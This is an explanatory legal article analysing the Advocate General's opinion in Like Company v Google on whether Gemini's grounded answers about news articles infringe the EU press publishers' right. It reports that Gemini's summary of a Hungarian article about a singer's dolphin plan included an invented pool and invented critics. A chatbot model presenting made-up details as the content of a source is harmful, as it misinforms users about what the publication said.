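# How the Advocate General's Opinion in Like Company v Google Applies the EU Press Publishers' Right to Gemini's Answers

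## The dispute, the press publishers' right and grounded answers

In *Like Company v Google* (Case C-250/25), a Hungarian web publisher is suing Google over how its chatbot Gemini answers questions about news articles. It is the first case on generative AI to come before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. A regional court in Budapest must decide whether Google infringed the publisher's rights, and it has asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU legislation on which the claim depends. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, advised the judges on how to answer.

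The central provision, Article 15(1) of Directive 2019/790, lets press publishers in the EU authorise or prohibit certain online uses of their publications. This press publishers' right is separate from authors' copyright in the articles. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar thinks that a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the right if the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. He thinks it can also infringe the right if the answer reuses the article's form of expression (its particular way of telling the story) so recognisably that the reader no longer needs to open the article. The facts in the article remain free for anyone to use, including in chatbot answers.

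The dispute concerns only part of the broader subject of AI and copyright. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, calls it "a specific subset" of the upheaval that generative AI is causing. People now routinely ask chatbots to present information from the web, including the news. Publishers object that AI companies take articles from their sites without permission or payment, and that the summaries may replace the articles and reduce the revenue that funds them. Szpunar also warns that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of what AI is changing.

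### The dolphin article

Like Company runs several news portals in Hungary, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. The company relies on advertising revenue, which depends on how many people visit its pages, according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). It therefore earns nothing from a reader who learns the story elsewhere and never visits.

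On 21 July 2023 the site ran an article about Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer who wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), drawing on the opinion, reports that he had wanted to do this for more than 20 years. The article also referred readers to other pieces about him on Like Company's sites. Later, an unidentified user asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the balatonkornyeke.hu article about the dolphin plan.

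Gemini's detailed answer described a purpose-built pool at Tihany, a peninsula on the lake, measuring 25 metres by 15 with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. (These figures do not quite match, since a full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.) It added that some critics feared the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. The article contained none of this. Google told the Hungarian court that most of the answer was "hallucination", the usual word for plausible statements that a language model makes up.

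This answer is an awkward example for a claimant who complains of copying, and Szpunar doubts that it infringed anything. But Like Company offers it to illustrate a wider claim that Google infringed its rights continuously between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024, first through Bard, as the chatbot was then called, and later through Gemini. (The CJEU's summary of the reference gives 7 February 2024 as the end date; the later documents give 31 May.) The dolphin article appeared more than five weeks after the start of that period, which led one early commentator to suspect a wrong date. The dates are consistent if the article is one instance among many.

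Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right. Rijo, citing the opinion, reports that the company confirmed at the hearing in Luxembourg that it does not claim copyright in the articles. A copyright claim would raise the question of who wrote each article and whether the writer had transferred the rights to the company. However, the press publishers' right expires sooner than copyright and can be enforced against fewer possible defendants.

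### Why the EU created the right

The European Union adopted Directive 2019/790 on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive) in April 2019. Its legislators explained their reasons for Article 15 in the recitals, the numbered preamble before the binding articles. They were concerned about news aggregators and media monitoring services, for which reusing press articles was an important source of revenue. Publishers had difficulty selling licences to these services and therefore recouping what they had spent on producing the news.

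Part of the difficulty was legal standing. A newspaper or news site combines work by many journalists, photographers and agencies, and a publisher without a right of its own has to show that it holds the rights to each piece before it can license or sue. Recital 54 describes licensing and enforcement under those conditions as "often complex and inefficient". Article 15 gives publishers their own right in recognition of their contribution, which recital 55 describes as organisational and financial.

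The Court of Justice gave a similar account in May 2026, when it ruled on a challenge by Meta, Facebook's owner, to Italian rules on payment for press content. Its press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), links digital change to a sharp fall in publishers' revenues, which threatened their business model and their role in democratic societies. The Court also treated the right as exclusive, meaning that a publisher can refuse permission as well as charge for it.

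The scope of the right was contested from the start. The European Commission's 2016 proposal would have protected publishers for 20 years, both online and offline. Before adoption, according to LexBlog, the legislators cut the term to two years because of concerns about freedom of information. They also limited the right to online use and exempted very short extracts and private individuals. Both sides in the Gemini dispute can find support in this history, because Parliament and the governments wanted to give publishers a right they could license but deliberately limited it.

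### What Article 15 covers

The right belongs to publishers of press publications who have their seat or principal place of business in the EU. Article 2(4) defines a press publication as a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing. The collection must be an individual item within a periodical or a regularly updated publication under a single title, such as a newspaper or magazine, and its purpose must be to inform the general public about news or other topics. A service provider must also publish it under its own initiative, editorial responsibility and control. Recital 56 includes news websites among its examples. Scientific journals do not qualify, nor do blogs that no such provider controls.

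Publishers can enforce the right against "information society service providers", the EU's term for businesses that supply services online, at a user's individual request and normally for remuneration. Search engines and news aggregators are typical examples, and Google, as the company behind the chatbot, is a possible defendant. The right does not apply to private or non-commercial uses by individual users, so publishers could not enforce it against the person who wanted to read about the dolphins.

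Article 15 reserves two kinds of act to the publisher, both taken from an older copyright law, Directive 2001/29. The first is reproduction, or copying, which the older directive defines very broadly. A copy may be direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, in any form, and of the whole or a part, so even one that exists for a moment in a computer's memory can qualify. The second is making available to the public, which means giving people access to the material at a place and time they choose, as any website does. A company can do the first without the second, for example by storing an article on a server nobody else can reach.

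The press publishers' right does not cover hyperlinks, individual words or "very short extracts" of a press publication. In recital 58, the legislators reasoned that such fragments need not undermine publishers' investments, but they also asked courts to interpret the exemption so that the right stays effective, given how massively online services were aggregating press content. Because the Directive sets no word count for a very short extract, judges must use this purpose to decide what qualifies, which is one reason the parties can disagree so completely about whether a chatbot's answer is short enough.

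Under recital 57, the right also should not extend to "mere facts reported in press publications", though Article 15 itself does not contain this exclusion. A recital cannot create a rule by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and much of Szpunar's reasoning starts from this one. He thinks the legislators wanted to protect the investment in producing a publication, not to give publishers a monopoly over the news.

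The ordinary exceptions to copyright also apply, including the one for quotation in criticism or review. Another exception, in Article 4 of the Directive, lets anyone copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining (automated analysis to find things such as patterns and trends) unless the rightholder has reserved its rights. Eleonora Rosati noted in IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* in May 2025 that Article 4 does not mention making available to the public. A chatbot company might therefore be allowed to copy an article into its system but still need permission to give the public access to it.

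Authors keep their own rights. A publisher cannot use Article 15 to stop a journalist from exploiting an article elsewhere, and it must give authors an appropriate share of what online services pay to use the publication.

The press publishers' right lasts only two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication, whereas an author's copyright in the EU lasts until 70 years after the author's death. For the dolphin article, the term began on 1 January 2024 and ran out at the end of 2025, before the Court of Justice had heard the case. The claim survives because it concerns what Google did in 2023 and 2024, but the right would not cover a chatbot's summary of the same article today. The two-year term also limits the claim, because Like Company's articles from 2021 lost their protection at the end of 2023, partway through the period it complains about.

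### How a grounded answer comes about

When the legislators wrote Article 15, they had in mind services that showed readers parts of articles, such as a headline, a snippet or perhaps a photograph. A chatbot writes new text, and it can draw on an article in two different ways.

One is training. Gemini runs on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Before release, the developer passes enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts its internal numerical settings until it predicts well. The process takes months and ends at a cut-off date, so a model that relies on training alone has no information about later events and is a poor source of news.

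The other way is grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. When the user asks a question, the system fetches web pages and gives their text to the model to answer from. According to the CJEU's press release, the aim is to make answers more accurate and reliable. Details vary between products, but for the dolphin request the sequence would run roughly as follows.

When the user types the question, the system turns it into one or more search queries, perhaps containing the singer's name, the Hungarian word for dolphin and the name of the website. A search engine looks these up in its index and returns a list of likely pages. The system then gets the text of one or more of those pages, either from the live site or from a copy the search engine already holds. Software splits the text into tokens, the small units that a language model processes, and adds them to the model's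 input alongside the user's question. The model generates an answer from this input, one token at a time, and the chatbot displays it, often with links to the pages it drew on. Fetching the article does not change the model's settings, so the system has to supply the text again for the next user who asks.

Gemini collects data using the database of Google's own search engine, according to the CJEU's summary of the reference. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) also reports, citing point 227 of the opinion, that the same Google bots index websites for search and scrape them for the chatbot.

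Copying can happen at two points in this sequence. While the system fetches and processes the page, it may make technical copies of the article, which no user sees. The answer on the screen may also reproduce enough of the article to count as a copy itself. Szpunar examines the two separately. An answer can contain only facts that anyone is free to use, even if the system had to copy the whole article to produce it.

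The distinction between training and grounding also affects proof. Neither copyright nor the press publishers' right stops someone from independently writing the same text, so a publisher has to show that the chatbot's output derives from its article. Rosati noted that this may be hard with language models, because outsiders often do not know what text a developer used for training. Derivation should in principle be easier to prove with grounding, since a system can record which pages it fetched for each question, although the provider holds those records.

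Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, a commentary on the copyright side of the reference, concludes with good reason that the chatbot almost certainly drew its dolphin answer from the live page rather than from its training. The press article appeared in July 2023, close to the start of the period in dispute, and models of this kind have cut-off dates well before their release. The user named the website and gave enough detail to identify the article. Google itself explained that the chatbot collects data through Google Search.

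That conclusion is probably right about training, but it is a little too confident about the page's role in the answer. The user's question already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so a model that had received nothing else could have written a fluent paragraph about them and invented a pool. A grounded model can also invent details, because text in the input makes some continuations more likely but doesn't force the model to keep to them. The made-up details are therefore consistent with either a badly grounded answer or an ungrounded one. Szpunar is suitably careful, writing that the chatbot has "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer users. He finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained its models on them. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, has called the whole reference "factually murky".

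### The questions and the course of the case

The Budapest Regional Court decided on 10 March 2025 to ask the Court of Justice for help. Like Company had requested this step, arguing that both sides needed to know how EU law treats a new technology before they could frame their cases properly. The court itself was unsure whether chatbots, which appeared after the legislation came into force, fall within its scope at all. Its request reached Luxembourg on 3 April 2025 and contained four questions, here in simplified form:

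1. If a chatbot's answer displays text that is partly identical to a press publisher's web page, and long enough to enjoy protection under Article 15, is that a communication to the public (the wider category that includes making available)? Does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns it has observed?
2. Does training a chatbot's language model involve reproduction?
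3. If it does, does the text and data mining exception in Article 4 permit that reproduction?
4. When a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer then displays some or all of its content, does the chatbot provider carry out an act of reproduction?

As Rosati observed, the Hungarian court's first question assumes that the material in the answer is protected, which is often disputed in journalism because facts are not protected. Much depends on that assumption in the case of the dolphin answer, because Google says that the answer repeated only some of the article's facts and that most of the rest was made up.

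The second and third questions are harder to connect to the case. The Hungarian court conflates training with answering, and describes a chatbot trained by "string searching", a method for finding text that has little to do with how a language model learns. The Wolters Kluwer commentary argued in 2025 that the reference misdescribed the process, and warned against settling the law on AI training in a dispute that did not involve any. Szpunar agrees that the two questions are hypothetical and advises the Court not to answer them, though he adds, for completeness, that EU law generally allows such training. The case's practical importance therefore lies in the first and fourth questions, which concern what the chatbot displays and who is responsible for it.

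The Court of Justice heard the case on 10 March 2026. The two parties, the European Commission and several Member States presented arguments, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*, a notice about Google's lawyers. The notice gave 3 September 2026 as the date for the opinion, but it came two months later. Szpunar attributes the opinion's unusual length to his decision to discuss the hypothetical questions as well as the relevant ones. His views on some of those questions are only provisional, and he reserves the right to refine them in later cases.

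An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a legal solution, in complete independence, before the judges deliberate, but does not take part in deciding the case. The proposal does not bind the judges. They often follow such opinions, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German report on the case, but they can adopt a different test or answer fewer questions. In late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation. Rosati had predicted in 2025 that judgment would probably come in 2027.

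In a preliminary ruling, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and sends the case back to the national court, which applies that interpretation to the facts. The judges in Budapest will therefore decide whether Google infringed Like Company's right, and they will have to work out what Gemini fetched. The ruling also binds other national courts that face the same issue, so the same test would govern a claim by a large newspaper group in Paris or Madrid.

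## The publishers' case for control over chatbot answers

Publishers start from the reason the EU gave for creating the right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The press publishers' right protects what publishers invest in producing news.
2. Publishers recover that investment when people visit their pages.
3. A chatbot takes the article itself as raw material and returns something that makes the visit unnecessary.
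4. The chatbot therefore uses the article in a way that the legislators of 2019 wanted publishers to control.

Like Company has made versions of all these points, some in its written case in Budapest and others at the hearing in Luxembourg.

### Investment and visits

Google accepts much of the premise about investment. According to the CJEU's summary of the reference, Google told the Hungarian court that Article 15 aims to compensate publishers for their investments while safeguarding users' freedom of expression and information. The two sides disagree about how much control publishers need to secure that compensation.

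SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* reports that Szpunar had already addressed the right in July 2025, in his opinion on Meta's challenge to the Italian payment rules. He said it should ensure publishers a fair share of the revenues that online services generate. This helps the publishers' case because it links the right to what a service earns from journalism, not just to the number of words it displays. But he also found that the right does not have "the general nature of copyright or other related rights", according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Nor does the right's purpose settle its scope, because legislators can want publishers to recover their costs and still give them control over only some of the uses that reduce their income.

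Like Company relies on advertising, so its income depends directly on visits. The link is looser for a newspaper that sells subscriptions, which may instead lose potential subscribers. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that online media traffic has dwindled as chatbot summaries increasingly replace linked search results. Tensions over compensation have led to complaints to EU and national competition regulators. The legal argument requires only that some answers replace some visits, and how many visits publishers actually lose to chatbots is a separate, empirical question.

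According to the blog post *First AI case on copyright* (2026), Like Company's lawyer took the economic point further at the hearing, arguing that chatbots will have no content left to show if publishers lose their revenue and go bankrupt. This is a good point about grounding in particular, since a chatbot cannot answer from an article that nobody could afford to write. However, it shows only that someone has to pay for reporting. Subsidies, a levy on AI companies or a new law could also achieve that, so the publishers still have to show that Article 15 already covers the use.

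### What Like Company asks for

Like Company told the Hungarian court that a service may use at most the title of a press publication free of charge without the publisher's consent. It also objected to measuring a "very short extract" against the length of the publication, because this could cause serious economic harm for longer texts.

The objection to a proportional rule is persuasive. If 5% of an article counted as very short, a service could take 300 words from a 6,000-word investigation, the length of many complete news stories. The claim about titles is much harder to defend. Article 15 exempts "individual words or very short extracts" and doesn't mention titles, so a short sentence from the body of an article seems to qualify as well as a headline does.

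Like Company supports its reading with the principle of effectiveness, which requires courts to interpret EU rights so that they work in practice. It argues that displaying anything beyond mere references harms online publishers, and that Article 15 would have no purpose if services did not have to pay for such uses. The last claim is overstated, because a right that covered only copied passages would still give publishers something to license to news aggregators and media monitoring services, the businesses the legislators had in mind. But Like Company can fairly reply that such a right would lose much of its value if readers moved from aggregators to chatbots.

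Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, focused on this point at the hearing. According to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*, he said the real question was whether publishers' rights have any practical force when AI tools answer users directly instead of sending them to the source. "Today, we are deciding the future of quality journalism," he told the judges. He also said the case could decide whether publishers keep any real bargaining power. Schrepel notes, however, that no competition authority has found that they have such power now.

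Like Company's complaint also extended beyond the chatbot. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union heard Like Company's submissions* (2026) lists Google Search, AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search) alongside Gemini. Including search matters commercially because many more people see AI summaries in a search engine than seek out a chatbot. But Google launched AI Mode only in 2025, after the period the Hungarian claim covers, so the Budapest court can hardly find that AI Mode infringed the right in this case.

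### Support from governments and the Commission

Hungary and five other Member States intervened, and *First AI case on copyright* reports that they "mainly supported the plaintiff", Like Company. Their support may have been weaker than this suggests. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News*, summarising a report by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes sharply diverging positions among the Member States, the Commission and the parties. Both accounts could be right, because the hearing also covered AI training and whether EU law applies to training on servers outside the EU. A government could agree with Like Company about chatbot answers but disagree with it about training.

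*First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026), by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, reports that the European Commission asked the Court to reject the whole reference as inadmissible. It also reports that the Commission gave its views in case the Court disagreed, and that these mostly favoured the publisher.

The Commission's most useful argument for publishers concerned how language models handle text. Google had explained that its system represents content as tokens and vectors (lists of numbers) and does not reproduce it. The Commission considered this irrelevant, partly because small companies cannot be expected to know the technical details and challenge an AI provider's account of them. That reasoning is unsatisfactory as a definition of copying, because whether a system copies an article can't depend on how much the article's publisher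 knows about computing. It makes more sense as an argument about proof, and someone at the hearing accordingly proposed that Google should have to prove that its system does not reproduce the content, since Google knows how the system works.

The Commission did not support the publisher on every point. According to Courthouse News, the Commission's lawyers urged the judges to distinguish training from output and said that detecting patterns across large datasets is not in itself reproduction. The press publishers' right covers only the "online use" of a publication, and Szpunar concludes that grounding is such a use and training is not. Publishers therefore have a stronger case on grounding than on training.

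### Why rewording by a machine should not matter

At the hearing, Google's lawyers stressed that Gemini generates new text by predicting one word after another. They argued that any resemblance to an existing article could result from probability, without the model having retrieved or reproduced that article.

In July 2025, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* that under EU law the effect of an act matters and the method generally does not. If an answer displays three paragraphs of an article, the reader has those paragraphs whether the software pasted them in or predicted them word by word. Szpunar agrees that prediction does not in itself take an answer outside the right. The publishers have a strong argument on this point, particularly with grounding, where the text of the article is part of the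 input from which the model predicts.

Hacker's argument works for answers that repeat the article's wording but is weaker for answers that don't. Hacker writes that Gemini "reproduced substantial portions of the protected content" in the dolphin answer, but much of that answer had no basis in the article. Hacker also cites the *Infopaq* ruling, in which the Court of Justice accepted that even eleven words can amount to a reproduction if they reflect the author's originality. But *Infopaq* was a copyright case about words that a company had copied exactly. Like Company does not claim copyright, and eleven words might well be a very short extract under Article 15.

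For reworded answers, publishers need an argument based on investment. Copyright protects an author's original expression, so someone who replaces all of that expression naturally escapes a copyright claim. The press publishers' right rests instead on the publisher's investment. When a chatbot rewrites a report on a council meeting, the answer still benefits from the publisher paying a reporter to attend and an editor to check the story.

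Machines also make rewording much faster. A journalist needs perhaps half an hour to rewrite a competitor's story, which limits how much anyone will rewrite. A language model can rewrite every article on a site within seconds of a request. If new wording were always a defence, an online service could put each article through a model and never need a licence. Szpunar accepts part of this argument. Rijo reports him as saying that paraphrase alone does not exempt an answer from the law.

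The argument from investment would extend the right too far. Publishers spend much of their news budget on finding things out, so a right that covered whatever they invested in would cover the facts themselves, which Recital 57 leaves free. Investment can explain why publishers have a right and why courts should not interpret it narrowly, but it can't by itself determine what a chatbot has copied.

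### A news page and an overheard fact

If a train passenger heard a stranger say that Kozsó still wants dolphins at Lake Balaton, and later repeated it to a friend, nobody could object. Google argues that Gemini's answer only referred to some of the facts in the article, which makes Gemini look rather like this passenger.

A publisher can point out that the passenger picked up a fact without copying any text, whereas a grounded chatbot depends on a system that obtains the text of the publisher's page. Copying text is one of the acts that Article 15 reserves. The publisher also pays to keep that page online and places advertisements beside the article to cover the cost. Unlike the passenger, who is making conversation, the company that runs the chatbot is providing an online service to the public.

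Article 15 already distinguishes between the reader and the chatbot company, so the publishers do not have to invent a distinction. Copying alone can't be the whole difference, because someone who reads the page at home also causes a computer to make a temporary copy, and may then tell friends what they read.

Google's best counterargument is that Like Company put the article on the open web for anyone to read. Like Company replied that it had consented only to search engines displaying its content within legal limits. It added that there could be no consent because Google had paid nothing. That last point is weak, because people can permit a use for free, but the rest is sound. Szpunar rejects the idea that free access implies a licence for chatbots. He took a similar view in an opinion on Belgian legislation on 19 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's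 *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers an online service's reuse of a publication that the publisher has already put online to be an autonomous act within the publisher's exclusive right.

That removes one defence, but it leaves open what counts as reusing a publication, as opposed to reusing the news in it.

### Replacing an article without copying it

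The weakest step in the publishers' argument is from "the answer replaces the article" to "the answer uses the protected article". A list of facts can replace an article too. Many people who wondered about the dolphins would be satisfied with a single sentence saying that the singer had not given up on the plan. Like Company would then lose a visit, even though the sentence used only an unprotected fact, and a radio bulletin could have the same effect.

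The problem is worst for short news items. Their value often lies in one or two facts, so they are the easiest articles to replace and have the least expression to copy. By contrast, a chatbot could copy several paragraphs of a long feature and still leave plenty of reason to read the rest. Lost visits are therefore a poor guide to how much protected material an answer contains. Hacker, for example, accepts that AI output may compete with the works used in training, yet concludes that the text and data mining exception covers the training and that legislators should deal with payment.

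Publishers have two replies. One is that a summary of an article is more than a list of facts. The user asked Gemini about a particular article, and a faithful summary would follow the journalist's choices about what to include, put first and emphasise. The Hungarian court also noted that different answers can display different parts of a publication, which a user might compile into something more extensive. Together, those parts may well exceed a very short extract if they are passages of text, but not if they are only facts. The reply is therefore strongest for analysis and features, and of little use for the dolphin answer, which included a pool that Gemini invented.

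The publishers would do better to look for the copying at the point where the system fetches the article than to treat the lost visit as evidence of it. Since a temporary copy can count as reproduction, a system that copies the article's text to produce an answer has used the publication, even if the answer contains only facts. The radio bulletin is different because its writer can read the story and report the facts without running a service that copies articles on demand.

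The lost visit becomes relevant later, when Google relies on an exception to justify the copy. Under EU copyright law's three-step test, exceptions must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Szpunar thinks AI training passes this test. Publishers can argue that grounding is harder to justify, because the system copies a current article to produce an answer that may immediately compete with it.

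The drawback of this reply is that the publisher's claim would depend on what happens inside the system, so two chatbots could give the same answer and only one of them infringe. Publishers would have to show what the system copied, which is why the burden of proof matters so much to them. They would also have to overcome the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining, both of which Google invokes.

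## The case for leaving chatbot summaries free

The main argument for leaving summaries free is that nobody owns the facts in a news story. Like Company could acquire rights in an article about Kozsó's dolphin plan, but not in the plan itself or in the fact that he hadn't given up on it.

This principle is much older than the press publishers' right. The Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, does not protect "news of the day" or facts that are merely items of press information. Szpunar applies the principle to Article 15. According to Reuters' *Google AI chatbot's use of press items may infringe copyright rules* (2026), he said the law protects "only the specific form of expression" and not the "mere facts" that press publications report.

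Newspapers constantly follow up stories that other newspapers broke, and people have to be able to repeat a claim to check or dispute it. If the first publisher of a fact controlled its use for two years, that publisher could charge others for discussing a public event or refuse permission to its critics. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, so courts must consider that freedom when deciding how far an intellectual property right extends.

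Someone who doesn't read Hungarian, or who has missed the first six months of a local planning dispute, can ask a chatbot what is going on and get an answer at the right level for them. If publishers could veto such answers, they would gain some control over who learns the news and in what form.

However, the principle concerns what people may say and doesn't settle how a company may obtain its material. Being free to repeat what a newspaper reports doesn't entitle anyone to take a copy from the shop without paying. Publishers can also appeal to freedom of information, because somebody has to find the facts before anyone can share them.

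### Google's defence

Google's lawyers argued before the Grand Chamber, a formation of 15 judges, that Gemini composes new text by prediction. Octavia Spineanu-Matei, the judge responsible for preparing the case, asked whether Google acknowledged a risk of "textual memorization", in which a model repeats passages from its training data. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad conceded that the risk could not be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but added that nothing before the Hungarian court showed Gemini copying any particular article.

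On the evidence so far, Google has the stronger argument on this point. Apart from its invented details, the dolphin answer contains little that Gemini could have copied except the singer's plan, which is a fact.

The invented details help Google against this claim, but they don't support the wider case for free summaries. Describing a pool that doesn't exist does not serve freedom of information, and a user who trusted the answer would have been misinformed about what balatonkornyeke.hu had published. Free summaries serve the public interest only if they are reasonably accurate, and an accurate summary has to stay closer to the article.

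Google also pointed to the user's role. The Wolters Kluwer commentary quotes its explanation to the Hungarian court that Gemini can show users a reworked version of an article they have supplied themselves. This would be a good defence if someone had pasted in an article and asked for a shorter version, because Google would not have fetched anything. In the dolphin case, though, the recorded request shows that the user supplied only a website's name and a subject, leaving Gemini to find the text. Whether the user is still the person legally responsible for the answer is a separate issue.

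Szpunar rejects Google's remaining argument, that publishers who make articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. The argument has some force, because a news site that wants visitors from search engines expects machines to fetch its pages and can use robots.txt to ask them to stay away. But a publisher may welcome a crawler that sends it readers without agreeing to a service that answers those readers itself.

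### Does it matter that the model writes new text?

Conrad's account is a broadly accurate description of a language model. A model that answers from training alone does not retrieve an article, and apart from occasional memorised passages it does not contain its training texts. If a publisher alleged that such an answer copied its article, Google could fairly reply that two texts about the same event often resemble each other, so the publisher should have to show more than a resemblance.

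This reply is much weaker against a claim about grounding, because the article is then part of the model's input and influences every word it predicts. Any close resemblance is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. The Google Search database that Gemini relies on also retrieves stored text, even if the language model connected to it doesn't.

The European Copyright Society criticised the Hungarian court for conflating the terms "chatbot", "large language model" and "search engine". Google's argument relies on a similar confusion, because it is about the model, whereas Like Company is complaining about the whole service, including the part that fetches articles.

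New wording alone does not free a summary from copyright, though Google could argue that it does, wherever the information came from. The Wolters Kluwer commentary compares the dolphin summary with Google Translate, which also feeds a web page's text into an AI model and returns different text. An English translation of a Hungarian article might share only the names with it, yet copyright law generally requires the author's permission to publish one, because it keeps the author's way of telling the story. A paraphrase in the same language can preserve just as much.

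The commentary draws a different lesson from the comparison, warning that courts that misunderstand the technology could restrict how individuals use publicly available pages. The concern is serious because people already rely on software to translate pages, read them aloud or shorten them, and a rule against machine-made versions of articles could affect all of these tools. This supports a careful definition of what publishers control, but it does not show that every text a model writes should be free.

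### The Google-funded case for paraphrase

The most detailed legal argument for leaving summaries free is *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), in which six academics conclude that Gemini's summaries do not infringe the press publishers' right. Google funded their research, but they say they worked in full academic independence and used only public materials, without access to Google's logs or technical documentation. They side with Google on all the main legal questions, and even conclude that users are responsible for any copying in the answers they request. The article therefore shouldn't count as independent support for Google, though the funding doesn't make its arguments wrong.

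They argue that Article 15 protects only text that a service takes word for word. They compare this to the protection that EU law gives performers and record producers. A record producer can stop others from copying a recording but cannot stop another band from making one that sounds similar. Likewise, they say, a publisher can stop others from copying its text but not from writing a different text about the same events.

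They also argue that the press publishers' right should not be broader than copyright. Copyright does not protect facts, or fragments too ordinary to show an author's creativity. If Article 15 protected them, a publisher could prohibit uses that the journalist who wrote the article could not. Publishers would also have to share the resulting revenue with journalists, even though the journalists had no right to control those uses. And a publisher might gain exclusive rights over articles written by AI, which copyright generally does not protect.

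The argument about breadth is persuasive for facts. If a newspaper could license the news that a minister had resigned, Article 15 would have created the monopoly that its drafters said they did not want. But the argument is less persuasive for fragments, because EU law already gives record producers more protection than copyright would. In *Pelham*, a 2019 case about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track, the Court of Justice held that even a very short sample, whether or not it is original, counts as a reproduction of the recording unless listeners can no longer recognise it.

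*Pelham* is also awkward for the word-for-word rule, since its test is whether people can recognise the material, not whether the copy is exact. Bonadio and colleagues rely on the case themselves, and later in their article they accept that "near-verbatim" text, or a string of distinctive phrases, could also amount to reproduction. This is sensible, because otherwise a service could replace every fifth word of an article with a synonym, or translate all of it, and owe the publisher nothing under Article 15. But it gives up the strict rule and leaves them fairly close to Szpunar's position, which also depends on whether the article's form of expression is recognisable in the answer.

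They also argue that Gemini's summaries fall within the exemption for very short extracts. They say the summaries mostly restate facts in compressed and independent language, with brief quotations at most, and compare them to the previews in search results.

This seems to be the wrong route to the conclusion they want. An extract is a piece taken from a text. A paraphrase that contains only facts takes no such piece, so it is free at any length and does not need the exemption. Length matters when the answer reproduces some of the article's expression, and many summaries would then be too long. Bonadio and colleagues put the dolphin article at 579 words. A 150-word summary that followed it closely would be about a quarter of that length, which is hard to describe as very short.

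They add the condition that the summary must not substitute for reading the original. They expect summaries to leave people with a reason to click through to the publisher's site, but legal analysis can't confirm this prediction about readers' behaviour. If it is wrong, many of the summaries they defend would fail that condition.

Two of their factual claims are also open to question. They say that Gemini "accurately recapitulated the key information" in the dolphin article, which is hard to reconcile with the imaginary pool. They also say that Like Company typed the request itself, but Rijo, drawing on the opinion, describes the user as unknown.

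They support free summaries but say that creators must be adequately paid. They recommend looking closely at proposals for a "permitted-but-paid" system, in which AI companies could use material without asking but would have to pay for it. Such a system would require new legislation and would preserve access to information better than giving publishers a right to refuse, though publishers could no longer hold out for a higher price.

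### Copies that a machine needs in order to read

Publishers can fairly respond to all these arguments about wording that the system may have copied the whole article before the model wrote anything. Defenders of free use reply that a computer cannot read without copying. If every temporary copy required a licence, people would still be free to use the facts in an article, but publishers could charge them whenever software did the reading.

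Google told the Hungarian court that, even if it had copied the dolphin article, two exceptions allowed it to do so: the one for temporary copies in Directive 2001/29 and the one for text and data mining. Bonadio and colleagues explain how each could apply to grounding. They say the temporary copies exist in buffers and caches only while the system prepares an answer, much like the copies a computer makes when someone opens a web page. Directive 2019/790 defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text "in order to generate information". In their view, a summary is such information, and the system had lawful access to the article because it was on the open web.

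This is a better argument than the one about predicting words, because it deals with what happens in grounding. But both exceptions have limits. The exception for temporary copies applies only if the copy has no independent economic significance, and a publisher can argue that a copy used to produce a commercial answer has some. Text and data mining usually means searching many texts for patterns, which is rather different from condensing one article for someone to read, even if the definition is broad enough to cover both.

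The text and data mining exception also would not justify an answer that repeated the article's expression. Even Hacker, who thinks the exception allows AI training, wrote for Verfassungsblog that it does not cover a chatbot's output.

It is also not certain that the copies were temporary. Bonadio and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the public record does not show how Gemini produced the answer. Gemini may have fetched the publisher's page, used a version in Google's index or found another site that had reproduced the article. A copy in a search index can last much longer than the few seconds a chatbot takes to reply.

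### The European Copyright Society's call for caution

The European Copyright Society, founded in 2012, is a more independent source. It says that no stakeholder funds or instructs it, and its opinions represent the views of a majority of its members. Its comment on the case appeared on 4 March 2026, six days before the hearing.

In its comment, the society calls Like Company's complaint "plausible" and directs most of its criticism at the Hungarian court's reference. It says the court confused different technologies, did not consistently distinguish the press publishers' right from copyright in authors' works, and mixed questions about training with questions about what a chatbot displays. The society fears that a broad ruling on such a poor factual basis could have far-reaching effects.

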